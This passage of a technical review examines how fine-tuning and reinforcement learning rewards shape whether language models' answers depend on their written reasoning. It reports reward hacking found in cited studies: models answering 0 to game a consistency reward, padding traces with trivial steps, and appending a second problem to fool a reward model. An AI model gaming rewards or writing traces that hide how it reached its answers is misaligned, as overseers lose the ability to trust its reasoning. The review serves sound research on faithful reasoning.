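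After reinforcement learning, the corrupted versions all recovered to about the same accuracy as the clean one, roughly 60%. Starting from eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to higher accuracy than starting from the full set of correct solutions (69.30% against 60.71%). Misra and colleagues conclude that a model mainly learns form from fine-tuning and finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning. They tested one small model on one dataset and measured only accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute everything that training achieves to the correctness of the training set.

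In the arithmetic experiment, the content of the traces must also have mattered, at least for accuracy. Correct and swapped traces had the same format, and in one version the same number of operations, but only the correct ones helped with long problems.

The style of training traces can also affect accuracy. Chandra and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B reached 17% on a set of competition problems after training on correct human solutions and 23% after training on traces from a larger model. Even traces that ended in wrong answers led to better results than the human solutions, and having a language model paraphrase the human solutions helped. They attribute this partly to the traces' resemblance to text the model would write anyway, and partly to the many valid steps in a trace that goes wrong late. Correctness mattered more on Countdown, a harder task of combining given numbers to reach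 a target. Three models scored 34–38% after training on traces with right answers and 16–21% after training on traces with wrong ones. A model trained on verified traces from a solver could therefore score lower than one trained on unchecked traces from a language model, for reasons unrelated to verification.

An experiment could separate these effects by having the same model write every trace and training on four sets of them. Two sets would use labelled sections and two would use free prose. In each format, one set would be filtered for correctness at every step and the other only for a correct final answer. The experimenters would then plant mistakes in the trained models' own traces, with the precautions already described for repairs and easy problems. ReFIne and its Plain baseline cover the two sets filtered on the final answer, and Sun and colleagues compared them on whether they mention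 a hint.

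## Outcome rewards, with and without worked traces first

Most reasoning models go through reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, and the reward often depends only on the final answer. In the maze study, this stage raised accuracy but made some traces less valid. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the answer with a known one. The name can be misleading because the program checks only the answer, not the steps.

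### One score for every token

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of *G* responses to the same question, and response *i* earns a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how well each response did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

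Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose a model answers the pens question four times, two of them correctly, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are then both 0.5.

| Steps | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30 | 30 | 1 | +1 |
| 12 × 3 = 38, 38 − 6 = 30 | 30 | 1 | +1 |
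| 12 × 3 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30 | 33 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 × 4 = 48, 48 − 6 = 42 | 42 | 0 | −1 |

Training makes the false line "12 × 3 = 38" more likely because the response containing it ended in 30. It also makes the two correct lines more likely in one response and less likely in another, although their text is identical.

The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\operatorname*{avg}_{i}\ \operatorname*{avg}_{t}\ \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

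The first term is an average over the tokens *t* of each response and then over the responses *i*. Here *ρ<sub>i,t</sub>* is the probability of a token under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" holds this ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. Clipping removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a fraction *ε*, often 0.2, in one round. The last term keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. At the start of a round every ratio is 1, and response *i*, which has |*o<sub>i</sub>*| tokens, changes the model in proportion to

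$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\Big[\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c_i\mid p)}_{\text{writing the steps}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a_i\mid p,c_i)}_{\text{writing the answer}}\Big]$$

These are the same two terms as in the fine-tuning loss, multiplied by the advantage. Neither measures whether the steps led to the answer.

Over many responses, this crude accounting can pick out good steps. If the model takes its answer from its steps, responses containing "12 × 3 = 38" will usually end in 32 and get no reward, so the false line becomes less likely. If the model takes a shortcut from the question to the answer, the reward doesn't depend on what the trace says. The advantages for any given step then average out to zero, and the steps drift while the answers improve. Outcome rewards should therefore improve steps that a model already relies on and do little for steps it ignores. *VeriGate*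 (2026) points out that a group in which every response gets the same reward does not change the model, because all the advantages are zero. So once a model always gets the pens problem right, its traces for that problem receive no further correction.

In an extreme case, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, rewarded the model for matching the most common answer among its own responses instead of the known answer. By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B had learned to make its responses agree by answering 0. In one chemistry problem, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0 and received full reward. A check against the true answer would have caught this, but it would also have penalised the correct working.

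### Forty puzzles

Yu and colleagues measured how outcome rewards affect causal importance (how late in the trace the answer settles) and sufficiency (whether another model can get the answer from the steps alone). They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, which generates over 100 kinds of puzzle automatically. The model had already been trained to follow instructions but had not yet been through RLVR. Each run used 20,000 puzzles and eight responses per puzzle, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning in each response.

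Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. On small sudoku grids, the model came to write that it would deduce the missing numbers, without giving any. Another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to write only "reasoning process here" on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. It had copied the placeholder from its instructions.

Causal importance could have fallen simply because the model had become better at answering immediately. Yu and colleagues tested this by training separate models on the same tasks without traces. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were, on average, about 5 percentage points less accurate at the end of training than those that answered directly. On tasks where either score had ended high, training with a trace gave an advantage of 18 points. The low-scoring models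 had therefore learned tasks that did not require written steps, and the reward did not favor continuing to use them.

Tasks that started with higher scores tended to finish with higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. This fits the idea that outcome rewards mainly improve steps the model already uses, but some tasks may just score higher than others at every stage.

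Changes in accuracy correlated only weakly with changes in causal importance (0.17, not statistically significant), but more strongly with changes in sufficiency (0.57). Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and sufficiency fell on 63% of the other tasks. But both scores also rose on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. How much a task requires written steps may therefore matter more than how much the model's accuracy improves.

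The results varied with model size. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7B model's sufficiency generally rose, but its causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks. Switching from GRPO to DrGRPO, a modified version, made little difference to the traces on the five tasks where Yu and colleagues tried it.

### Worked traces before the rewards

The scores may have been low because the model rarely wrote useful steps at the start, so there were few for the rewards to reinforce. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar limit for answers. Reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often, but did not increase the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts.

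Yu and colleagues tested this explanation on eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero. These included rotating a matrix, counting the 1s in a binary number, small sudoku grids and Go problems. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write worked solutions, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on some of them, and then ran the same outcome-based training as before. The approximate scores at the end were:

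| Worked traces used | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked traces and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of traces. Part of the rise in causal importance may come from copying the answer, since a worked solution often states it near the end. Copying explains the rise in sufficiency less well, because that score is computed after the answer is deleted from the trace.

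The experiment is good evidence that worked traces can make a model's later answers depend more on its steps. It offers no evidence that verifying those traces would add anything, because the paper describes no check on the steps and no filter for right answers. o3-mini was prompted to write clear intermediate steps that a student could learn from and a verifier could follow, but the paper doesn't report that anyone verified them.

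The results with small sets suggest that much of the benefit came from the form of the traces. Two solutions cannot teach a model much about eight kinds of puzzle beyond what a worked solution looks like. Misra and colleagues used eight GSM8K examples with false sums, and these also gave reinforcement learning a good start, at least for accuracy. Yu and colleagues would have needed another set of traces, with the same layout but wrong steps, to separate the effect of form from that of correctness.

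The fine-tuning also left out the answer term of the loss, so it trained the model to write steps but can't have directly taught it to take an answer from them. Presumably the model already tended to use detailed working when it had written some, and the outcome rewards then favoured working that led to right answers. If so, a model's answer may come to depend on its working without the proposed benefit of verified traces, which is that they teach the model to take its answer from a reliable last line.

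Rahman and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama models using a different measure, in which OpenAI's o3 judged whether a response's reasoning supported its answer. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on eight mathematics problems, it came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, while two smaller Qwen models took 170 and 302. Supporting reasoning accompanied a much smaller share of the Llama model's correct answers than of the Qwen models'. In other runs, the Llama model learned deliberately wrong answers almost as easily as right ones, which suggests that it was memorising the answer to each question.

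Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of the model on 43,500 mathematics prompts, either with long reasoning traces or with final solutions only. After the same reinforcement learning, the models that had seen traces more often gave answers that their reasoning supported. The effect was stronger when the model was first trained on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The researchers call the traces verified, but their filter checked only that each one ended in the right answer and fitted a length limit. The traces also contained nearly four times as many tokens as the solutions, so the two groups differed in the amount of training as well as its content. Because o3 judged only the finished text, its judgments could show that the reasoning supported the answer more often, but not whether the answer depended more on the reasoning.

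### Rewarding the scores directly

Yu and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no worked traces. They added one of their two scores to the ordinary reward for each response:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

SR is sufficiency and CIR is causal importance, which the researchers measured at ten points in the trace to save computation. A weight of 1 worked best for both. Each reward raised its own score and generally raised the other, while final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary outcome training. Three more runs with the causal-importance reward supported the accuracy finding. The researchers did not repeat the sufficiency runs because of the cost of calling the second model. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks that the original model almost never solved, since the scores carry no information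 about how to solve the puzzle.

The stricter score, SR−, which ignores restatements of the question, rose too, so copying the question into the trace doesn't explain the whole gain.

Better scores did not always come with better reasoning. One puzzle asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A model trained with the sufficiency reward calculated that both possible patterns needed 10 swaps, then answered −1 because the two numbers were equal. If the −1 were deleted, a reader would probably answer 10 with or without seeing the question, so the trace would still count as sufficient. On the same kind of puzzle, a model trained with the causal-importance reward filled two lists with what look like random three-digit numbers and answered 557. That answer may well depend on the lists, but a step checker would reject them.

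Another weakness of the causal-importance reward is that it favours any trace that keeps the answer unpredictable until near the end, whatever the earlier steps contain. A planted-mistake test would be a useful separate check on models trained this way, because the reward does not directly train them to pass it.

### An audit of outcome-trained proofs

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from outcome rewards on logic problems. Their generator, ScaleLogic, produces a list of facts and rules in made-up words, followed by four candidate statements. It builds a proof for each statement, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one premise, so only one statement follows from the list. The problems they audited needed proofs up to eight levels deep and could involve "and", "or", "not" and "for all".

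They trained Qwen3-4B with DAPO, an extension of GRPO that, like GRPO, gives every token in a response the same advantage. A response received a reward of 1 if it gave the right statement in the required format and 0 otherwise. Accuracy rose from 34% to 90%. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on 100,000 proofs verified by the solver Z3, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Unlike o3-mini's solutions, these proofs were fully verified traces.

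Wang and colleagues then sampled four responses to each of 500 new problems and kept the responses with correct answers. A program extracted every plain claim that someone did or did not have a property, except suppositions, and a theorem prover checked whether each claim followed from the problem.

| | Outcome rewards only | Fine-tuning on verified proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 2,000 | 1,768 | 1,941 |
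| Average claims per response | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Claims that follow from the problem | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Responses that explicitly derive the answer | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Responses in which earlier claims entail the answer | 89.4% | 97.7% |

The last row probably understates the quality of the outcome-trained model's reasoning, because the strict audit could fail a valid argument that skipped a step or reached its answer by eliminating the other three statements. The figures are impressive for training that never rewarded individual steps. However, the audit did not include the original model, so it can't show whether outcome rewards made the traces better or worse.

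A trace counts as verified only if every step passes, and the two models are much further apart by that standard. The outcome-trained model averages 50.5 claims per response with an error rate of 5.4%, or nearly three errors per response. If errors were independent, about 6% of its responses would contain none, compared with 89% of the fine-tuned model's. Errors probably cluster in certain responses, so 6% is likely too low, but a strict filter would still reject many traces whose answers had adequate support.

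Fine-tuning on the verified proofs also made the model worse at other tasks. Its average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%, whereas outcome training raised it to 55.7%.

### How both findings can hold

The audit tests whether the answer follows from the earlier claims (entailment), while causal importance tests whether the model needed those claims to reach its answer. An outcome-trained model could therefore write claims that entail its answer but have a causal importance near zero.

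That explains only part of the contrast, because sufficiency, like entailment, is a property of the text, and it fell on 17 of the 40 puzzles. The rest probably comes from the tasks and the models. Wang and colleagues designed ScaleLogic to make shortcuts difficult. Each problem uses new nonsense words, and the generator chooses the broken premise at random and shuffles the facts and the candidate statements. Finding the provable statement also takes a search that is hard to do in a single pass. Many of the ReasoningGym puzzles, by contrast, could be learned without a trace. Wang and colleagues also used a different, somewhat larger model and allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

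Response lengths give some indirect evidence that a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. The average response shrank from 1,700 tokens to 900 when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the answer's format, and to 1,200 when they gave rewards at random. It grew to 5,600 when they rewarded right answers. The extra text apparently helped the model earn its reward, which would be surprising if its answers did not depend on what it wrote. Changing one claim in the middle of a trace would test this more directly.

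The model fine-tuned on verified proofs may be the less faithful of the two, even though it did better in the audit. With only 6.6 claims per response, it had little room to try out four candidate statements in writing. It may have picked a statement early and then used the proof to justify it. Researchers could test this by cutting its traces after the first claim and asking for an answer. If the answer rarely changed, the search for the right statement took place outside the written steps.

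## Rewarding each verified step in reinforcement learning

An outcome reward makes the line "12 × 3 = 38" more likely whenever the response still reaches the correct answer, 30. A process reward scores that line separately, so training can discourage the line while encouraging the answer. The training method has to turn each step's score into an advantage for that step's tokens, either by adding the score to the advantage of the whole response or by using it to scale that advantage. Experiments with both approaches have produced traces with fewer wrong or unsupported steps, but they offer much less evidence on whether answers came to depend on the steps in the trace.

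### Wrong steps behind right answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. Human raters checked 200 right answers per model for wrong steps. The "trace error" is the share of right answers with at least one wrong step.

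The paper's best-known result is a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, but the two figures come from different models. PaLM-540B, a larger model given only a few worked examples in its prompt, had the 14.0% error rate. The 3.4% came from a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained against a reward model, which had learned only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Even so, the reward model's scores agreed with human verdicts on the steps 85% of the time, and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer.

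Comparisons within the study are more informative. For every row below, a reward model picked the final response from 96 samples.

| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewards from a model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions only | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a model trained on human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

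The first two rows are the best evidence that step-like rewards improve the steps. Both start from the same model, which had seen only five worked solutions, and trace error falls by more than half. The last two rows are less encouraging, because reinforcement learning on step scores didn't lower trace error once the model had imitated human solutions. Most of the improvement in those rows came from using a reward model to select among responses. With a majority vote instead, the imitation model's trace error was 11.4%.

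With majority voting, training with feedback on final answers alone produced nearly as many correct answers as imitating full solutions (23.5% wrong versus 22.3%), but more trace errors (19.8% versus 11.4%). All the trace figures are noisy, since the 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree on an error and 22.8% if one was enough. Uesato and colleagues also caution that a written trace may not represent the network's internal reasoning, which their raters could not observe.

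### Rewarding a match with the reference

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two rewards with everything else held fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. The reward was a mixture with weight *λ*:

$$R=\lambda\,\frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{total steps}}+(1-\lambda)\,[\text{answer is right}]$$

The accuracy figures below cover all 1,319 test questions, and the other columns cover a sample of 45. A valid trace has no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

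| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces | Steps that match the reference | Difference in length from the reference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |

The process-only model got the most answers right but produced the fewest valid traces. The paper's abstract says process-only training led to more valid steps and to trace lengths closer to the reference, but the table contradicts both claims. The process-only model also did worst at matching reference steps, which is what its reward was for.

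Part of the explanation is that the reward credited a step for matching a calculation in GSM8K's reference solution, not for being valid. Suppose a model spreads the £6 discount over the 12 pens, works out that each now costs £2.50, and multiplies by 12 to get £30. Every step is valid, but only the last number appears in the reference solution, so the trace would get about a third of the credit. A trace with two matching steps could get more, even if it contradicted itself between them.

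The accuracy gain also has a simpler explanation than better reasoning. The last calculation in a reference solution normally gives the answer, so the "process-only" reward included some reward for the right answer. It also provided information about which intermediate numbers were right, which the outcome reward did not.

The trace results also need caution. The process-only model wrote 10 valid traces out of 45 and the outcome-only model wrote 18, a gap that could be due to chance. The mixture's 27 is harder to attribute to chance, but Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once. Their sample was also harder than the test set, since a third of its questions needed six or more steps, compared with 11% overall. A small share of outcome reward may well stabilise the traces, but a larger share did not improve accuracy, which was 57.40% with an even split and 49.30% with 90% outcome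 reward, below outcome reward alone.

### A separate advantage for each proof

Lean can check a step in place of a reference solution. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic questions that ask whether a claim is true, false or unknown, given a list of facts and rules. The model writes three labelled paths. The Positive path contains an argument for the claim and a Lean proof of it, the Negative path contains the same for the claim's negation, and the Unknown path contains an argument that the facts and rules don't settle the claim. Each path ends in a yes-or-no verdict, and the model then gives its answer.

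The whole response earns a global reward for a right answer and a correct format. Each path *r* of response *i* also earns a local reward:

$$R_{i,r}=\lambda_p\,R_{\text{path}}+\lambda_v\,R_{\text{proof}}+\lambda_c\,R_{\text{cons}}$$

*R*<sub>path</sub> is 1 if the path's verdict is right, and *R*<sub>proof</sub> is 1 if Lean accepts the proof. *R*<sub>cons</sub> is 1 if the verdict agrees with both the proof's result and the final answer. The Unknown path has no proof, so it gets no proof reward. Failing to prove either a claim or its negation doesn't show that neither can be proved.

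GRPO's usual formula turns the global rewards into an advantage *A<sub>i</sub>*. It also compares each path with the same path in the other responses, which gives a local advantage *A<sub>i,r</sub>*. A token *t* inside path *r* then receives

$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\lambda\,A_{i,r}$$

while tokens outside the paths, including the final answer, receive only *A<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose four responses all answer "true" to the claim that the pens cost £30, and all four Positive paths endorse the claim, but Lean accepts only two of the proofs. The model learns nothing from outcome rewards because all four responses get the same reward. If every weight in the local reward is 1, the two accepted paths get 3. The other two get 1 because they lose the proof point and also lose the consistency point, since they claim a proof they don't have. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.15, so the tokens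 in the accepted paths get a local advantage of +0.87 and those in the rejected paths get −0.87.

Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters where this credit is assigned. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on 1,700 questions from six datasets, before any repairs at test time.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.00% |
| Random rewards | 91.94% |
| Global reward only | 92.70% |
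| Local credit to the matching path | 93.67% |
| Local credit spread over the whole response | 90.76% |
| Local credit to a random stretch of text | 86.86% |
| Positive and Negative credit swapped | 72.75% |

Misdirected credit did serious damage, so the model clearly responded to it. Well-directed credit helped only slightly, beating the global reward by less than one percentage point, or about 16 questions. Random rewards alone produced most of the gain that the global reward did. The paper's headline accuracy of 96.53% includes a further test-time stage in which the model could repair each failed proof up to three times using Lean's error messages.

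The verification also covers only part of each path. Lean checks the formal proof and the reward checks the verdicts, but nothing checks the individual sentences of prose, so a bad sentence next to an accepted proof is still rewarded along with it. The share of proofs that Lean accepted rose from 42.3% to 76.4% over the repair rounds, but when no proof passed, the system used the answer the model had written anyway.

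The consistency reward comes closest to testing the link between steps and answer. It would penalise the equivalent of writing "36 − 6 = 30" and answering 33, but like other checks on finished text, it can't show whether the steps or the answer came first. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and proof success but did not test whether changing a path changed the answer.

### Credit for steps that use the evidence

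In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) scale a response's advantage instead of adding to it. They trained models on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and sometimes removed a necessary document so that the right response was "I don't know". Each question comes with an evidence set, the minimal list of facts needed to answer it. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gives each sentence of the trace a verdict *V*, which is 1 if the sentence draws only on that evidence and 0 otherwise.

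The reward for the response depends on the model's shares of right answers (*x*<sub>0</sub>) and wrong answers (*y*<sub>0</sub>) before training. A right answer gets a reward of *y*<sub>0</sub>, a wrong answer gets −*x*<sub>0</sub>, and declining to answer an answerable question gets 0. On the MuSiQue dataset, Qwen2.5-7B began with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong. With those rates, guessing has a positive expected reward only if the model has more than about a 78% chance of being right.

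The method then multiplies each token's contribution to training by a factor that depends on the verdict on its sentence:

$$M=\begin{cases}\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,V & \text{if } A_i>0\\ \alpha+(1-\alpha)(1-V) & \text{if } A_i\le 0\end{cases}$$

The best results came with *α* = 0. At this setting, training reinforces only the supported sentences in a response with a positive advantage, and discourages only the unsupported sentences in a response with a negative advantage. It would not penalise the correct lines that plain GRPO penalised when the model answered 33.

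"Faithful" in this paper means grounded in the required evidence. Gui and colleagues state that the judge does not assess logical validity, so a step such as "12 × 3 = 38" might pass because it uses the right price and number of pens. By this measure, the share of faithful steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while plain GRPO produced no meaningful rise. A rise is unsurprising because the same judge provided both the training signal and the measurement.

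The ablation separates the effects of the method's two parts. The figures are averages over three datasets for Qwen2.5-7B. In the remaining responses, the model wrongly declined to answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| With the new reward for responses | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| With step scaling | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| With both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the drop in wrong answers came from the new reward that makes declining to answer worthwhile, which does not depend on the steps. Step scaling lowered accuracy by itself, but when combined with the new reward, it restored the accuracy lost under that reward.

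Gui and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a dataset the models had not been trained on. Their method reached 86.9% accuracy, against 72.3% for plain GRPO. The paper reports that faithfulness within correctly answered problems was 68.3%, against 52.3% for plain GRPO. But those percentages are shares of all steps, including steps in wrong answers, so they rise when more answers are right. Among only the steps that led to right answers, 79.5% were faithful, against 72.7% for plain GRPO, which is a smaller gain.

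One of the paper's checks bears slightly more directly on whether the answer depends on the steps. When a MuSiQue trace used all the required evidence, the answer was right 72.9% of the time before training and 91.2% after. The model could have begun to rely more on its steps, but it could also have simply improved, since overall accuracy on the MuSiQue test set rose almost as much, from 59.2% to 75.7%. No experiment in the paper changed a step to see whether the answer changed.

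### Replacing the first unsupported sentence

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second, unrelated method called FaithRL. It targets small reasoning models that answer questions about a passage, and a sentence is again "faithful" if the passage supports it. Before training, the passage supported 67.4% of the answers that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave on a set of news questions, but only 6% of the model's traces had no unsupported sentences. Many of the unsupported sentences were irrelevant to the answer, so Nie and colleagues ablated the steps to find the ones that mattered most. In 39.1% of traces, the passage supported all of these key steps.

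When the answer is right, a small checking model gives each sentence of the trace +1 or −1. The more interesting part of the method is what happens at the first unsupported sentence. The program cuts the trace there, keeps the supported opening and has the model write a new continuation. If the original response earns *R* and the revised one earns *R*′, the credit divides as follows:

$$\text{shared opening: }\frac{R+R'}{2},\qquad \text{old ending: }-\frac{R'-R}{2},\qquad \text{new ending: }+\frac{R'-R}{2}$$

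Each ending's credit is its reward minus the average reward. If the old ending led to a wrong answer worth 0 and the new one to a right answer worth 1, the old ending gets −½ and the new one +½.

This resembles an experiment on the trace. If a model takes a shortcut to its answer, replacing the unsupported sentence won't change the answer, so both endings will earn the same reward for the answer. If the model uses the sentence, the two rewards can differ, and the comparison will favour the better sentence. The answer's reward therefore gives more feedback on steps that influence the answer than on steps that don't. But the design doesn't make the model rely on its steps, and sentences the model ignores still get the direct rewards of +1 and −1.

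Across five datasets, the share of answers that the passage supported rose from 66.2% to 79.8% for the DeepSeek model, and its accuracy score rose from 44.9 to 62.3. Plain GRPO reached 77.3% support, but its accuracy score fell to 38.7. Because these figures measure the answers, they show that the training worked but not that the answers came from the better traces.

### Judging a whole trace for consistency

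*CRAFT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the whole trace rather than individual steps, but its reward includes a check that few others have. The model writes a plan, a list of documents it will rely on, its reasoning and an answer. Qwen3-Max, a large language model, then makes four yes-or-no judgments: whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only the listed documents, whether those documents support its claims, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The method combines the average of these judgments with separate rewards for format, citations and the correct answer. In this paper, "faithful" means passing these checks for grounding and internal consistency.

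The last check can catch a correct answer that contradicts the reasoning before it. In one example, the untrained model was asked for the average income in the home country of a television programme's creator. It identified the creator as Aaron Spelling, but confused him with someone in another document and concluded that he was English. It then gave the average income for the United States, which was the right answer.

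On MuSiQue, the faithfulness score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 58.25% to 80.35%. It rose to 71.20% without the judge's reward, so the judge accounted for less than half of the gain. Two human annotators assessed 500 traces and agreed with the judge 93% of the time. On whether the answer followed from the reasoning, they agreed with it 96% of the time, so the judge is probably fairly good at checking consistency between the two.

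A high consistency score on MuSiQue is weak evidence that the model's answers came from its reasoning, because a similar model did just as well without writing any. CRAFT includes a version that writes only an answer, trained with the same method but without the judge. On MuSiQue, this version gave exactly the right answer 56.25% of the time, compared with 54.35% for the model that wrote the full trace. On another dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model that wrote the full trace did much better, at 78.72% compared with 67.15%.

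### When every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* keeps step scores in reserve. If some responses to a question are right and others wrong, the model learns from the outcome reward alone. If all of them are wrong, outcome rewards provide no guidance, and the method turns to a process reward model. It gives the tokens of step *j* the total of that step's score and all later ones, then compares the totals within the group:

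$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here *r<sub>i,k</sub>* is the score of step *k* in response *i*, and *c̄* and *σ*(*c*) are the mean and standard deviation of all the totals. A step gets credit for the steps that follow it as well as for its own quality. (The "verifier" in the method's name checks only the final answer. The step scores are a learned model's guesses.)

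Restricting step scores in this way improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy, especially on a set of competition problems called AMC. With restricted step scores, the model solved 72.1% of GSM8K problems and 27.7% of AMC problems, compared with 67.7% and 7.2% with step scores on every question and no outcome reward. Multiplying the step scores into one reward for the whole response gave only 31.2% and 3.6%. Plain GRPO reached 71.1% and 15.1%, so even the restricted step scores hardly helped on GSM8K's school problems. The experiments measured accuracy and reward-model scores, but not whether the model's answers causally depended on its reasoning.

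### Padding and fooling the checker

Process rewards, unlike outcome rewards, give a model an incentive to add correct steps that don't contribute to its answer. Suppose the reward is the share of correct steps, so a trace with one right line and one wrong line scores 1/2. If the model adds eight lines such as "6 + 0 = 6", all of which a calculator would accept, the score rises to 9/10.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports this behaviour. When part of the reward depended on the average step score, models split simple operations into many tiny steps. Under a different reward without a penalty, they put the whole solution into a single step, which could earn a perfect score of 1 out of 1.

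*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes work that identified adding up step rewards as a main cause of such exploits. That work substantially reduced them by using the lowest reward still to come as a step's value, instead of the sum. With the lowest score, eight easy lines can't make up for one wrong line. VeriGate uses sums, so it could still reward padding on the questions where its step scores apply. Five filler steps that score 0.9 each give the first step a total of 4.5, while two useful steps at 0.95 give it 1.9. Comparing responses within the group removes this advantage only if every response pads equally.

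Scaling avoids part of the problem, since an extra supported sentence adds no reward. In Gui and colleagues' GSM8K test, their model wrote about 3.7 steps per problem, compared with 4.3 for the plain GRPO model. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, reward each supported sentence, and a model could easily collect those rewards by copying from the passage. They added a penalty based on information gain to counter such exploits.

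A model can also find wrong steps that a learned checker scores highly. In *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), a process reward model gave 0.973 out of 1 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. Training can teach a model to exploit such errors regularly. *ScalePRM* describes models that appended a second problem to their response. The reward model graded that problem instead of the real one and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell to almost zero.

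### Whether a sound checker solves the problem

Any reward for the text of a trace may teach the model to write what the checker scores highly, regardless of how the model computes its answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. In *VeriGate*'s experiments, training directly on one reward model's scores raised the average score from that reward model to 0.51, but the same responses scored 0.03 on an independent reward model.

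Supporters of verified traces can reasonably reply that these failures involve checkers that judge appearance, and that a sound checker of validity leaves much less room for them. A calculator will reject "12 × 3 = 38" and Lean will reject a false proof, however confident the tone, so the model has to write something true to earn the reward.

The reply works for false steps if the checker covers the whole trace, but often it doesn't. VeriLogic, for example, leaves the prose unchecked. The reply doesn't work for padding, because padding consists of valid steps, which a checker accepts.

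Rewarding each verified step works less well for linking the steps to the answer. A model that does the pens sum in one pass can earn the outcome reward through that shortcut, and earn the calculator's reward by writing the correct step "12 × 3 = 36" only to satisfy the checker, without using it to reach the answer.

If a model reaches its answers through a shortcut, process rewards may make the shortcut harder to detect, because they remove the false steps that might have warned a reader without removing the shortcut.

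The reply is stronger for problems too long for the model to solve in one forward pass. For these, better steps should lead to better answers, so the step and outcome rewards should reinforce the same behaviour. Even then, the link between the steps and the answer comes from the outcome reward.

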